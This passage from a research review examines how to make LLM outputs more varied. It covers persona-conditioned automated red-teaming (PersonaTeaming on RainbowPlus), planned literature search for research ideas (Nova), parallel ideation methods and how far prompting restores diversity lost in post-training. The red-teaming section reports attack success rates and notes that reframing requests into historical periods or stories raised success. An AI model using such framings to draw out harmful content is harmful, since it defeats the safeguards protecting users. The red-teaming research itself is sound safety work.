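PersonaTeaming changes an attacker's prompt by describing a person whose point of view the attacker should write from. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming that uses the same kind of grid. The personas included red-teaming experts, such as a political strategist, and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor.

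The system can use one persona throughout or generate new ones as it goes. When generating new ones, it has a model write a persona for the current prompt and a judge model score how well the new and current personas suit that prompt. The system keeps the persona with the higher score. Each comparison takes three extra model calls.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six target models. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The table gives averages over the six targets.

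| Attacker's prompt | Attack success rate | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The most successful persona, the historical revisionist, moved requests into earlier historical periods. It did not make the wording more varied, and in the 2025 test, which used only GPT-4o as the target, diversity fell from 0.61 to 0.51. Generated experts improved both measures. They also worked better with the grid than on their own, succeeding 23% of the time compared with 16% in the same test, so personas seem to complement an archive rather than replace it.

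These scores are weak evidence that personas widen the range of strategies. Diversity here is 1 minus a version of self-BLEU that compares single words, so mentioning a persona's job, family or home town can raise the score without any change in strategy. The words most typical of successful attacks by generated users included "story", "narrative" and "craft compelling", which suggests that many of these attacks relied on storytelling. Neither paper counts successful strategies. Deng and colleagues also caution that generated personas can be stereotypical and are no substitute for people with relevant experience.

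Personas may be more useful when people write them. All 11 practitioners in one study were surprised by attacks a system generated from personas they had written, and said they would not have thought of those directions themselves. Some held back when writing in the first person and went further with a fictional character.

### Planned reading for research ideas

Researchers can also broaden what a model reads before it proposes an idea. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a system for this in *Nova*, which is unrelated to Avestimehr and colleagues' NOVA model of discovery loops. The system starts from one paper and writes 15 short ideas, drawing on the paper's references, recent popular work and ten general methods of scientific discovery. For each idea, the model plans which fields to search, reads the papers it finds, writes ten new ideas and keeps three. Three rounds of this produce 405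 ideas. The system groups them into 100 clusters and develops the idea at the center of each.

Hu and colleagues report that their system, Nova, produced 3.4 times as many unique, novel ideas with planned search as without it. Searching without a plan helped less, yielding 44 such ideas after three rounds, compared with 31 for a version that neither searched nor planned. In a blind comparison of four systems, ten experts gave Nova's ideas 37.5% of the top places, compared with the 25% expected if the systems were equal.

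More than 80% of Nova's final ideas passed a similarity test like the one Si and colleagues used, which only 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas passed. The two figures are not comparable, because Nova generated far fewer ideas per topic and kept only one from each cluster before the count, which removed many near-duplicates. The model also assessed novelty against only the ten most similar papers it found. The number of new ideas stopped rising after three rounds.

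Planned reading may not correct a preference for particular kinds of idea. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, assistants proposed even more combinations of existing work when they read summaries of full papers instead of abstracts. Nova's ideas could come from more fields and still mostly combine two methods.

### Planned directions and the cost of variety

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), Ibrahim, Azad and Baten looked for ways to generate varied ideas in parallel without first producing "anchors", which are examples for the model to avoid. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 outputs per set.

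The simplest method tells the model to give an answer that stands out from others it might give. A stronger method first asks the model for five broad directions, then requests 30 answers in each, with the same instruction added. The anchored methods generate a full set of answers, show the model some of them, and ask it to write new ones that differ.

The table compares three methods with ordinary requests. The gains and costs are for GPT-5.4. The last column, averaged over all three models, shows how many outputs each method took to spread as widely across clusters as 150 outputs from ordinary requests.

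| Method | Gain in mean embedding distance | Token cost | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 1.1 times | 17.9 |
| Five planned directions | 0.17 | 1.6 times | 7.4 |
| Seeing its own and two other answers | 0.17 | 3.7 times | about 7 |

Planned directions gave GPT-5.4 as much variety as the anchored method with less than half the tokens. They gave the other two models slightly or clearly more variety than the anchored method did. Automatic quality scores also rose. The anchored methods were still better at making each answer differ from the one most similar to it, so a team that mainly wants to avoid near-copies might accept using more tokens.

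Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the tokens needed for the same spread. Five planned directions would need about 8% of the tokens used for 150 ordinary outputs, the simple instruction 13% and the anchored method 17%. The estimate assumes that token use rises in proportion to the number of outputs. This slightly favors the planned directions, because their planning call uses the same number of tokens however small the set is.

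These were creative tasks, and the researchers did not test whether any output was useful to someone. For an attack or a hypothesis, the relevant figure is

cost per useful distinct output = total cost / number of outputs that work and are not duplicates

where the total includes failed attempts, running the target, judging and any human review. None of the trials in this section reports this figure for attacks or research ideas, though their procedures give some idea of the generating cost. BARE needs two model calls per item. Verbalized sampling is cheap if the user keeps all five answers, but it produces five times as much text as needed if the user keeps only one. Nova writes 1,965 short ideas to arrive at 100, before counting its searches. If testing one hypothesis takes weeks, that expense hardly matters, whereas a red team running thousands of attacks would notice a doubling of the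 cost per attack.

A model that plans its own directions can also omit the one that matters. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a variation that samples a separate plan for each answer at a high temperature, then writes the answer at the normal temperature. This allows more than five directions, but the plans still come from the same assistant. The technique lists used in red teaming and the directions that researchers assigned to teams of agents can include approaches the model would not propose.

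### How much can a prompt restore?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that changes at inference, when a finished model generates text, cannot by themselves solve the loss of diversity. Their main evidence is that switching off a model's reasoning did not restore variety. They did not try asking for several answers at once, assigning personas or having the model plan different directions, so their conclusion covers more than they tested.

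Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against it. They had checkpoints of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling therefore kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept about a quarter.

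An assistant writing five poems in one reply can deliberately make each one different from the last, which separate samples from a base model cannot do. The prompt could therefore have raised the average distance between poems without restoring two-thirds of the original distribution. That is enough for a user who wants a varied set, but rare kinds of output may still be missing, as they mostly were in the mathematics problems studied by Tan and colleagues.

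Zhu and colleagues also argue that prompting cannot close the gap with base models, but in some of their tests it closed most of the gap between GPT-4o and the Llama base model. When GPT-4o wrote emails one at a time, their mean similarity was 0.574. Asking for several in one reply reduced it to 0.363, compared with 0.350 for the base model. For mathematics problems, the same change reduced similarity from 0.427 to 0.347, compared with 0.313 for the base model. GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers, so these figures don't show how much of its own base model's variety GPT-4o recovered.

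Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's and assistant's turns in a chat make answers more alike, even at high temperatures. Some of the narrowing therefore depends on the prompt's format, which developers can change without retraining the model.

Together, these results support a weaker version of Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion. Post-training changes what a model produces by default, but prompts can recover a useful part of the lost variety, especially when they ask for several answers in one response. If a kind of attack or idea is still missing after such prompts, it is reasonable to try sampling from a base model, because the post-trained model may no longer be able to produce it reliably even on request.
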